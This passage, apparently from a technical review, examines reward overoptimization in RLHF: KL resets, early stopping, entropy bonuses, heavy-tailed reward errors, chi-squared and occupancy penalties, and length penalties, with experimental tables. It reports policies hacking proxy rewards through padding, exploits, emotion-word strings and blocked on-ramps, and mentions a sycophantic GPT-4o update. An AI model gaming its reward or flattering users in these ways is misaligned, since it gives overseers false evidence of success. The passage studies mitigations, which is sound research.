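| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them.

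The experiments also tested whether k rounds with weight β match a single run with weight β/k, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Resets at β = 0.3 and a fixed reference at β = 0.06 gave similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but resets gave a significantly higher gold reward. (The match is slightly off because 1,200 steps make six rounds, which correspond to β = 0.05.) The two policies must therefore differ, and at least one run did not reach the formula's optimum.

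The gain from the resets might simply come from a weaker penalty. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues ran the smaller Pythia model with a range of fixed weights and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial model. None of the fixed weights matched the resets. So in this setting, two versions of the KL penalty gave different gold scores at the same KL divergence, whereas Gao and colleagues found no such difference when they varied only the weight.

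They also ran a control that kept the reference fixed at the initial model but gave the penalty weight β/i in round i, so each round had the same optimum as with resets. This decreasing weight did notably better than a constant one but worse than resets. Part of the benefit of resets thus comes from loosening the penalty gradually, and the rest must come from changing the reference.

Their explanation is that training needs time to settle after each reset. At the start of a round, the gradient grows and the proxy reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and so does the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses. The next round begins where the reward model is more accurate, and the new penalty keeps the policy near that region. A schedule that only lowers β still pulls the policy toward the initial model. Two results fit this explanation. Longer rounds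 gave a better tradeoff between gold reward and KL divergence, and resets changed the results of DPO, which has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, by less than two points. But this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from one small model, and the reward model could also have become more accurate because the policy's responses became easier to compare.

Gao and colleagues had predicted a gain from training in stages, but for a different reason. Suppose that developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons before each of k stages, and that each stage covers a distance of d/k, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the total gold score is

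k · (d/k) · [a − b · log(d/k)] = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

which is b · d · log k more than a single run would give. Ackermann and colleagues kept the same reward model throughout, so this argument can't account for their result.

Resets also lost their advantage in the reward-model experiments that compared gradient regularization with a KL penalty. These experiments used general instructions instead of summaries. With policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, resets came within half a point of the KL penalty's win rate, and with 3 billion they fell 3.6 points short. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure twice more with 1.5 billion parameters, and resets did better than the KL penalty once and worse once. One difference is that they stopped these runs early, based on the win rate on training prompts. If resets mainly delay the decline, a good stopping rule could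 make them unnecessary. But the task, reward models and judge also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of early stopping.

### Stopping on a distance or on a measured decline

The identity between early stopping and a KL penalty applies when the developer fixes the stopping point in advance, as a number of steps or a KL budget. Such a rule uses no information about true reward. In the four-response example under mirror descent, the developer would have to know beforehand that the best stopping point is near a KL divergence of 0.24. If D were an excellent answer with a true reward of 4, the rule would stop training at the same point, even though true reward would still be rising.

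A developer who can measure true reward on held-out prompts can decide when to stop without knowing any of this. With the reward in the original example, the measurements after successive steps would be 0.374, 0.404 and 0.293, and the developer would go back to the policy from the second step. If D were excellent, the measurements would keep rising and training would continue. A given KL penalty would produce the same policy in both cases, because the proxy reward and the reference model are the same. However, the developer can only choose among the policies that training passes through. In the example, using the length penalty and the ensemble together leads training through different policies and reaches a higher true reward.

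Karwowski and colleagues derive another stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, based on an assumed limit on how wrong the proxy can be. For a single prompt, we can treat the proxy and true rewards as vectors with one entry per response, each with its mean subtracted. A training step is the vector of changes in the responses' probabilities, and it raises the expected true reward if its angle with the true reward vector is less than 90°. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, any step within 90° − θ of the proxy reward won't lower the expected true reward, and training should stop before the first step outside that range.

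The only information this rule adds is θ. In the four-response example, the angle between the two rewards is 136 degrees, mostly because of D. A developer who knew this could not guarantee that even the first step would help, although it does. If the developer wrongly assumed 20 degrees, they would approve all four steps in the earlier table of KL-regularized policies, including the last, which takes the true reward below zero.

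A held-out score is noisy and may fall by chance, so in *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping only after two declines in a row and keeping the best earlier version of the policy. They want to free up processors on a platform where many customers train models at once. They tested the rule in a simulator, with reward-model training as 80 percent of the workload. In 60 percent of those runs, the held-out score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then declined. In the others it kept rising, apart from noise. The table gives percentages.

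| Stopping rule | Overoptimized runs that it stopped | Stopped runs that were overoptimized | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point, at 50 or 65 percent of the run | 100 | 57.1 | 64.5 |
| Plateau in the training loss | 38.3 | 57.0 | 24.7 |
| Two declines in a row in the held-out score | 99.3 | 98.3 | 1.5 |

A fixed stopping point can't distinguish healthy runs from the others, so it ends both. Training loss is little better, since it levels off at about the same time in both. Evaluating every 5 percent of the run saved 24 percent of the planned computation, but evaluating every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent. A rule that waited for four declines before stopping almost never took effect, because so few measurements remained after the peak.

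These results show that the rule can detect a decline in a noisy score. Zhang and colleagues built the decline into simulated scores and trained no language models, so they did not test whether a real held-out score falls when true reward does. The score may not fall if the held-out measure has the same flaw as the proxy. Benchmarks and user trials looked good before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so a stopping rule based on them would have let training continue.

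## Do an entropy bonus and other distance measures protect as KL does?

An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty to the uniform distribution, so it pulls the policy toward random text instead of the starting model. Other measures of distance from the starting model differ mainly in how heavily they penalize a policy for making rare responses common.

### The optimum with an entropy bonus

Together, a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight α act as one KL penalty to a flattened starting model, and the optimum becomes

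π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β)).

This is the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone, raised to the power β/(α+β) and renormalized. The bonus therefore moves all the odds in that policy closer to even. If a hack is less likely than a good response under the KL penalty, the bonus raises the hack's odds relative to the good response. It helps only if the hack is already the more likely of the two.

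The table shows this in the four-response example.

| Weights | A, plain | B, good | C, padded | D, exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL 1 | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.214 | 0.029 | 0.871 | 0.404 | 0.238 |
| KL 1, entropy 1 | 0.306 | 0.354 | 0.249 | 0.092 | 1.093 | 0.262 | 0.514 |
| KL 0.5, entropy 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.279 | 0.252 | 0.323 | 1.950 | −0.045 | 1.898 |
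| Entropy 1 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.869 | 3.628 | −0.826 | 5.726 |

Adding the entropy bonus to a KL penalty of weight 1 triples the share of the exploit D and lowers the true reward below the untrained model's 0.299. Replacing half of the KL penalty with the bonus is worse, and replacing all of it is worst. The bonus helps only when the KL penalty is too weak. With a KL weight of 0.5 and no bonus, D is the most likely response and the true reward is −0.100, so adding the bonus, which flattens the policy, raises the true reward slightly, to −0.045.

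With an entropy bonus alone, the true reward is negative at every weight, because D has a higher proxy reward than B and is therefore always more likely. A very large weight only brings the true reward close to zero, because the policy then picks all four responses almost equally often.

The example understates the problem, because real language has far more bad responses than good ones. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about e^541 strings of 50 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. With α = 0.05, a sensible answer would have to score 27 points above the gibberish to be as likely as all the gibberish combined. But real training stops long before it reaches such an optimum, so we can't tell from the formula what an entropy bonus does in practice.

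### Training with entropy in place of a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Some runs used a KL penalty and others an entropy bonus, all with the same training code. GPT-4o mini judged the models' summaries against reference summaries.

Their bonus differs from the one in the formula. To keep the bonus from favouring longer responses, they divided it by length and trained on

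r(y) − (α/|y|) · log π(y),

where |y| is the number of tokens. For a 50-token summary, this makes the bonus 50 times weaker than the same α would be without the division. The optimum also changes, to log π(y) = |y| · (r(y) − λ)/α − 1, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. But the reference model is still missing from it. Among responses of equal length, the one with the highest proxy reward is still the most likely, however rare it was before training.

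At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the KL penalty worked well, every model trained with the entropy bonus soon overoptimized, whatever the bonus's weight. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with all six weights even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting point, though it trained well with a KL penalty at 10⁻⁶.

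Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast with the KL penalty, which is large and consistent.

They also found that the entropy term rose in the runs that overoptimized and fell in the stable ones. This doesn't show that entropy causes overoptimization, since an overoptimized policy may simply write more erratic text. To test this, they reversed the term's sign so that training penalized entropy. With a weight of 10⁻⁶, this prevented overoptimization in the smallest model, but no weight produced a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The bonus therefore seems to have contributed to overoptimization, at least in the smallest model, but removing it doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

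Their explanation is that the entropy bonus does not pull the policy back toward the starting model. A KL penalty does, because it grows as the policy drifts, whereas the bonus rewards a response more as it becomes less likely. The drift between successive versions of the policy supports this explanation, since it stayed bounded with the KL penalty but kept growing with the bonus. Tightening PPO's clipping range to as little as 10⁻⁴ did not stop the growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

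The same objective works much better when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. SimPO is a popular method of this kind that does well without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO follows from the entropy-regularized optimum just as DPO follows from the KL-regularized one, except that SimPO also divides by response length and requires a fixed margin between the preferred response and the other. They suggest that the margin and the fixed data take the place of the reference model. A policy trained this way is never rewarded for a response outside the data, so it has less opportunity to learn a reward hack.

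### Entropy as an aid to exploration

Developers usually add an entropy bonus for a different reason, to keep the policy trying varied responses so that it doesn't settle on a mediocre one. The ordinary bonus seems to do little in language models even for this purpose. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of possible responses, of which very few are optimal. The paper proposes measuring entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting the bonus's weight automatically during training. That should help with the gibberish problem, because a plain bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over tokens that make no sense.

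Exploration is most useful where the reward is trustworthy. *DAPO* (2025) trains a reasoning model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. It omits the KL penalty because the policy has to move far from the starting model. With such a reward, a rare response that scores high is usually a new way to solve the problem rather than an exploit of the reward.

In the four-response example, if D were an excellent answer with a true reward of 4, the entropy bonus alone would give a true reward of 3.52, and the KL penalty only 0.55. The bonus produces the same policy here as it does with D's original true reward. So a gain from entropy in mathematics training is not evidence that entropy protects against a flawed reward.

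### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail when a few responses have enormous errors in their proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then get a huge proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward.

The result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare among the reference model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The sum Z in the formula for the KL-regularized optimum is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted policy π* doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

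Such a policy is easy to construct. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so the average error is 1.5. For some high threshold t, the policy writes responses with errors above t with probability 10/t. It leaves relative probabilities unchanged among the responses above t and among the rest. The average error above the threshold is 1.5t, so these errors contribute 15 points to the average proxy reward, whatever t is.

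| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Policy probability of exceeding t | Average error | KL divergence | Average of π(y)/π₀(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16.4 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.02 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

In the last row, only one response in 100,000 comes from the group with extreme errors, so the average true reward hardly changes, provided that the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the construction works for every heavy-tailed distribution. Some policy always reaches the target proxy reward within the KL limit, however high the target and however small the limit.

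Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the harm shown by their construction, since the policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model. Training appears hugely successful but has achieved nothing. They also point out that reinforcement learning might not find such a policy, because other policies score highly too and the outcome depends on the course of training.

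The problem also arises without KL divergence. Suppose we sample responses from the reference model and keep only those with a proxy reward above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward does, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises.

With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in average reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β shrinks. Weakening the penalty would then be harmless, but Gao and colleagues observed the opposite. Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors and true reward are not independent in practice.

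This matters a lot in one of their examples, where the true reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and none of the distributions is heavy-tailed. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings the average true reward back to zero.

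### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

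Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that get high scores from Starling. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy gets a huge reward with a tiny divergence.

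The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, heavy tails don't seem to be the usual cause of overoptimization in reward models like these. Future rewards could be heavy-tailed, as financial profit is. A trading agent trained on capped profit would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

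A KL penalty can also fail because the reference model gives hacks too much probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a reference model that imitates a trusted person by Bayesian inference. In unfamiliar situations, such a model must give some probability to actions the person would never take. The KL limit must then be fairly tight to keep the agent from reaching near-maximal reward, and the developer can relax it only extremely slowly as training data grows. Part of the problem is that KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the policy's chosen action becomes less likely under the reference model. A policy that always takes an action with a reference probability of one in a thousand has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats.

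### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence avoids the logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y from π, of π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1.

For the policy that always takes the one-in-a-thousand action, the chi-squared divergence is 999. In the heavy-tailed construction, the average ratio (last column of the table) grows a hundredfold with each row, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

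The optimum has a different shape too. Maximizing the average reward minus (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π₀) requires r(y) − β · π(y)/π₀(y) to be the same for every response that the policy gives. As long as no probability reaches zero, this yields

π(y) = π₀(y) · [1 + (r(y) − m)/β],

where m is the average proxy reward under the reference model. A response's probability now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. The table compares the two penalties at nearly equal KL divergence.

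| Penalty | A, plain | B, good | C, padded | D, exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1 | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.214 | 0.029 | 0.871 | 0.404 | 0.238 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.510 | 0.209 | 0.005 | 0.846 | 0.505 | 0.239 |

The two penalties give different true rewards at the same distance from the reference model. The gap is larger when each uses its best weight, with a true reward of 0.674 for chi-squared and 0.405 for KL. Chi-squared does better because it suppresses D and uses the freed divergence on B. The padded response C keeps about the same share because it was already common and no large ratio is involved.

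Huang and colleagues use the ratio to limit the damage from reward errors. Let C(π) be the average ratio, which is χ² + 1, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error when it compares two responses from the reference model. When it compares a response from the policy with one from the reference model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error to

ε · √C(π).

If a penalty of γ · C(π) is subtracted from the proxy reward, the error can exceed the penalty by at most ε²/(4γ), however far the policy moves, because the possible error grows with the square root of C(π) while the penalty grows with C(π) itself. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large average ratio, as in the heavy-tailed construction.

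A strong penalty also holds the policy back from good responses. Huang and colleagues balance this restriction against the protection the penalty gives. They prove that, with a suitable weight, the shortfall against any given competing policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is that policy's average ratio and n is the number of comparisons. The result assumes that the method can represent the true reward.

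### Tests of chi-squared on language models

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to DPO by adding the ratio itself to the log ratio in its loss. The method therefore uses both penalties, and the logarithm prevents any probability from reaching exactly zero. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

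| β | Passes over the data | DPO | With chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

The chi-squared version tolerates a small β and long training far better than DPO does. But the best results of the two methods differ by 0.7 points, well within the noise, so a developer who tunes DPO carefully may gain nothing by switching. The same β also restrains the model more in the chi-squared version, which stayed much closer to the starting model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the two would differ at equal KL divergence. Çağatan and Akgün later reported that they could not reproduce the chi-squared results.

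These results concern training on fixed data. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that when developers can collect new comparisons during training, the total shortfall over T rounds can grow as slowly as log T. The proof covers a general family of divergences, so it gives no reason to prefer chi-squared to KL.

Chi-squared's protection against heavy tails also has a limit, because it requires the reward to have finite variance. The change in average reward can't exceed the square root of the product of the reward's variance and χ². In the earlier construction, where the variance is 0.75, a gain of 15 points therefore requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. But if the error exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and the same construction would drive both the KL and chi-squared divergences toward zero.

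*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar protection for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). Any fixed limit on the divergence keeps the reward bounded if the reward's tail is lighter than any power of x, even if it is heavier than an exponential.

### Action probabilities and states visited

When a language model gives a single answer, a regularizer only has to constrain that response. An agent that acts over many steps also changes its own situation, and small changes in its choices can add up. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.01 at each step, it totals 10 over a thousand steps.

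*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes penalizing differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In one example, an insulin controller's proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At any glucose level, the trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so its action probabilities look similar. Over time, though, it leaves patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

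They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero on the reference policy's behaviour. They then prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ],

where both gains are relative to the reference policy, σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy, and χ² compares the two occupancy measures. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. A developer can estimate ρ by rating samples of the reference policy's behaviour, without having seen any hacks.

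In the four-response example, ρ is 0.63, because D is too rare under the reference model to lower ρ much. The bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.415 for the chi-squared policy in the earlier table, but only 0.242 for the KL-penalized policy at the same KL divergence, which is less than the untrained model's true reward. The two policies' actual true rewards are higher, at 0.505 and 0.404 respectively.

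Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed, and an unrestrained policy blocks the on-ramps so cars on the highway go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best weight for each penalty. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
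|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

The choice between penalizing action probabilities and penalizing visits matters more here than the choice of divergence. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, penalties on action probabilities barely improved on the reference policy or fell short of it, while penalties on visits clearly helped. Chi-squared beat KL in every environment when applied to visits to state-action pairs, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld. When applied to action probabilities, neither divergence was consistently better.

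For the language model, penalizing differences in visits is the same as penalizing differences in actions because each response is a single action. Chi-squared and KL differed by 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The clearer advantage of chi-squared was that it worked over a wider range of weights, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the visit and action penalties to differ once developers train language models over many turns of conversation or tool use.

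A penalty on visits still fails if the best behaviour is too far from the reference policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. They compared a safe reference policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that hacks the proxy, and checked whether any penalty weight would make the penalized objective rank the policy trained on the true reward first. They repeated this for ten training runs, with both divergences and two ways of adding randomness to the policies.

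No weight worked in any run, with either KL or chi-squared, in the gridworld where a switch makes harmful rocks appear ten times as valuable as diamonds. In another, where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell that a supervisor watches only half the time, some weight worked in between 40 and 100 percent of runs. In the other two gridworlds, some weight worked in between 0 and 60 percent of runs. A weight strong enough to rule out the hack often ruled out the genuine improvement too, and replacing KL with chi-squared rarely changed that.

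## Do length penalties and reward ensembles add protection to a KL penalty?

A length penalty and an ensemble change the proxy's scores, whereas replacing KL with another measure of distance does not. In the four-response example, adding both to a KL penalty raised the true reward substantially, but that example contains exactly the two errors they correct. How much they help in practice depends on which errors real reward models make.

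### Why reward models overrate long answers

People who compare two responses tend to prefer the longer one, though often only slightly. Sometimes they have good reason, since the longer response may contain more information. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer response won 56 percent of comparisons in WebGPT (answers to general questions, with human labels), 60 percent in Stack (answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and 63 percent in RLCD (conversations with automatically generated labels).

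Reward models trained on these data depended on length far more than that. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the reward model was about each training pair. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it had learned little from them. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. Length seems to be easy to learn from such data, while most other aspects of quality seem to be hard to learn.

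They also balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD a correlation of 0.62 remained even after balancing. Balancing worked best on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and won 57 percent of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

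Rule-based rewards can have the same bias. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a video and earns reward for matching a reference list. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, and extra words carried no penalty but might produce a match. The model therefore learned to write long strings of emotion words.

### What a KL penalty already does about length

Trainers usually charge the KL penalty token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a longer response can cost more. If the log ratio between policy and reference model averages k per token, a response of L tokens costs β · k · L. With β = 0.04 and k = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens costs 0.4 points and one of 230 tokens costs 0.92. A longer response has to earn the difference. (The effect disappears if the trainer averages the penalty over the tokens instead of summing it, as some implementations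 do.)

But the KL penalty grows only with tokens that the policy has made more likely, so a longer response raises it only by containing more such tokens. Suppose that at some point the reference model would end its answer 90 percent of the time, and the policy always continues. Continuing adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL term. If the policy then writes just what the reference model would have written after continuing, the remaining tokens add nothing. With β = 0.04, the penalty for the whole extension is 0.09 points, however long it is. In the four-response example, the KL penalty on the padded response C likewise depends on how often each model writes it, not on its 400 tokens.

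The experimental results are uneven in the same way. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL weight from 0.04 to 0.12, the average length on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120. On Stack it fell only from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose from 94 to 97. In all three cases the judge preferred the policy with the weaker penalty.

### How much of the reward gain was length

To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into 20-token groups and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. A gain within a group can't come from a shift to longer groups. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on length, which peaked at a target of 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset. All the policies had 7 billion parameters, and simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged the results.

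| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with triple the KL weight | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, length only and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

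The 2 percent for WebGPT is unreliable because PPO lengthened the responses so much that few groups contained both old and new ones. The 15 percent from the run with the stronger KL penalty is probably a better estimate. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so it had less to gain by writing more.

The similar win rates in the fourth and fifth rows suggest that training on the learned rewards improved the policy little more than training on length alone. A bias toward long answers in the simulated annotators may explain part of this, but not all of it, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers on WebGPT than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), and these won only 48 percent of comparisons.

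The last row shows that without the KL penalty, the policies trained on length wrote much more on WebGPT and RLCD and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler is unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty pushes the policy to lengthen its answers with real description instead. If so, a KL penalty can make even a very poor reward fairly harmless.

### Adding a length penalty to a learned reward

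Singhal and colleagues also tried a length penalty alongside the usual KL penalty. They added (1 − L/N) · σ to the reward, where L is the response's length, N is a maximum length, and σ is the recent standard deviation of the reward. With this penalty, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened responses from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

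*ODIN* (2024) gives a more favourable result. It reports many training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, with different KL weights and other settings. GPT-4 compared the responses with the starting model's. Since GPT-4 also tends to favour longer responses, the experimenters plotted its verdicts against average length and looked for the best result at each length. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from the reward improved on the KL penalty alone. Raising the KL weight also kept responses short, but it held the policy near the starting model and lowered its score.

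Correcting the reward model worked better still. The experimenters gave it two outputs, trained one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and discarded the first before reinforcement learning. Eight students who compared responses of similar length preferred this version to the length penalty at all three lengths tested. One likely reason is that a fixed penalty per token removes only a linear relation between length and reward. Some length bias remained, though. When people had preferred the shorter response, the original reward model scored it higher 39 percent of the time and the corrected one 45 percent.

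Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

R · 1 / (1 + α · L/L̄),

where L̄ is the average length of the current responses to the same prompt. They trained chat models on a learned reward and scored them on two benchmarks. The table gives each score, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

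| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary training lowered the smaller model's AlpacaEval score, while training with the length factor raised it above its starting value. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained without the factor improved greatly, so the two benchmarks give conflicting evidence about whether it was overoptimized. Either way, half of the text that GRPO produced was unnecessary.

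### Length penalties in reasoning models

For reasoning models, by contrast, the length penalty itself can be the flaw in the reward, because a check of the final answer is usually sound and a long response may contain work the model needs.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a case in which a KL penalty did not prevent overoptimization of a reward that included a length penalty. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token, and a KL penalty of weight 0.04. After 50 training steps, the average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy, the true reward, had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. On these figures, the proxy reward, accuracy minus the length penalty, rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

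A smaller penalty may not help, for a reason that follows from a formula in Li and colleagues' paper. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the only differences in reward come from length. With a penalty of λ per token, a response of length L then gets the training signal

−λ · (L − average length) / (λ · standard deviation of length),

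and λ cancels. However small the penalty, the policy learns to be brief on exactly the problems where it may need to think longest. In their experiments, subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward for every λ they tried.

With the multiplicative factor, a wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the policy gains nothing by shortening it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 60.1 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1 percent and 11,079 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The factor depends on the lengths of the policy's other responses, so it isn't a response-level penalty, and no fixed change of reference model would have the same effect.

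Others apply the penalty selectively. A common version penalizes length only in correct answers, but *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that mixing length and correctness this way still often lowers performance. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty on correct answers that weakens as the share of correct answers to a problem falls. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a penalty on the whole response cut length by more than 56 percent but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 points, and that distributing the penalty over individual reasoning steps hurt accuracy less.

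### What a length limit leaves in place

A limit on length has no effect on hacks that are already short. The brackets and invented tags that wrongly raised the judge model's scores in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments add very little text. In the four-response example, exploit D is as short as the good answer.

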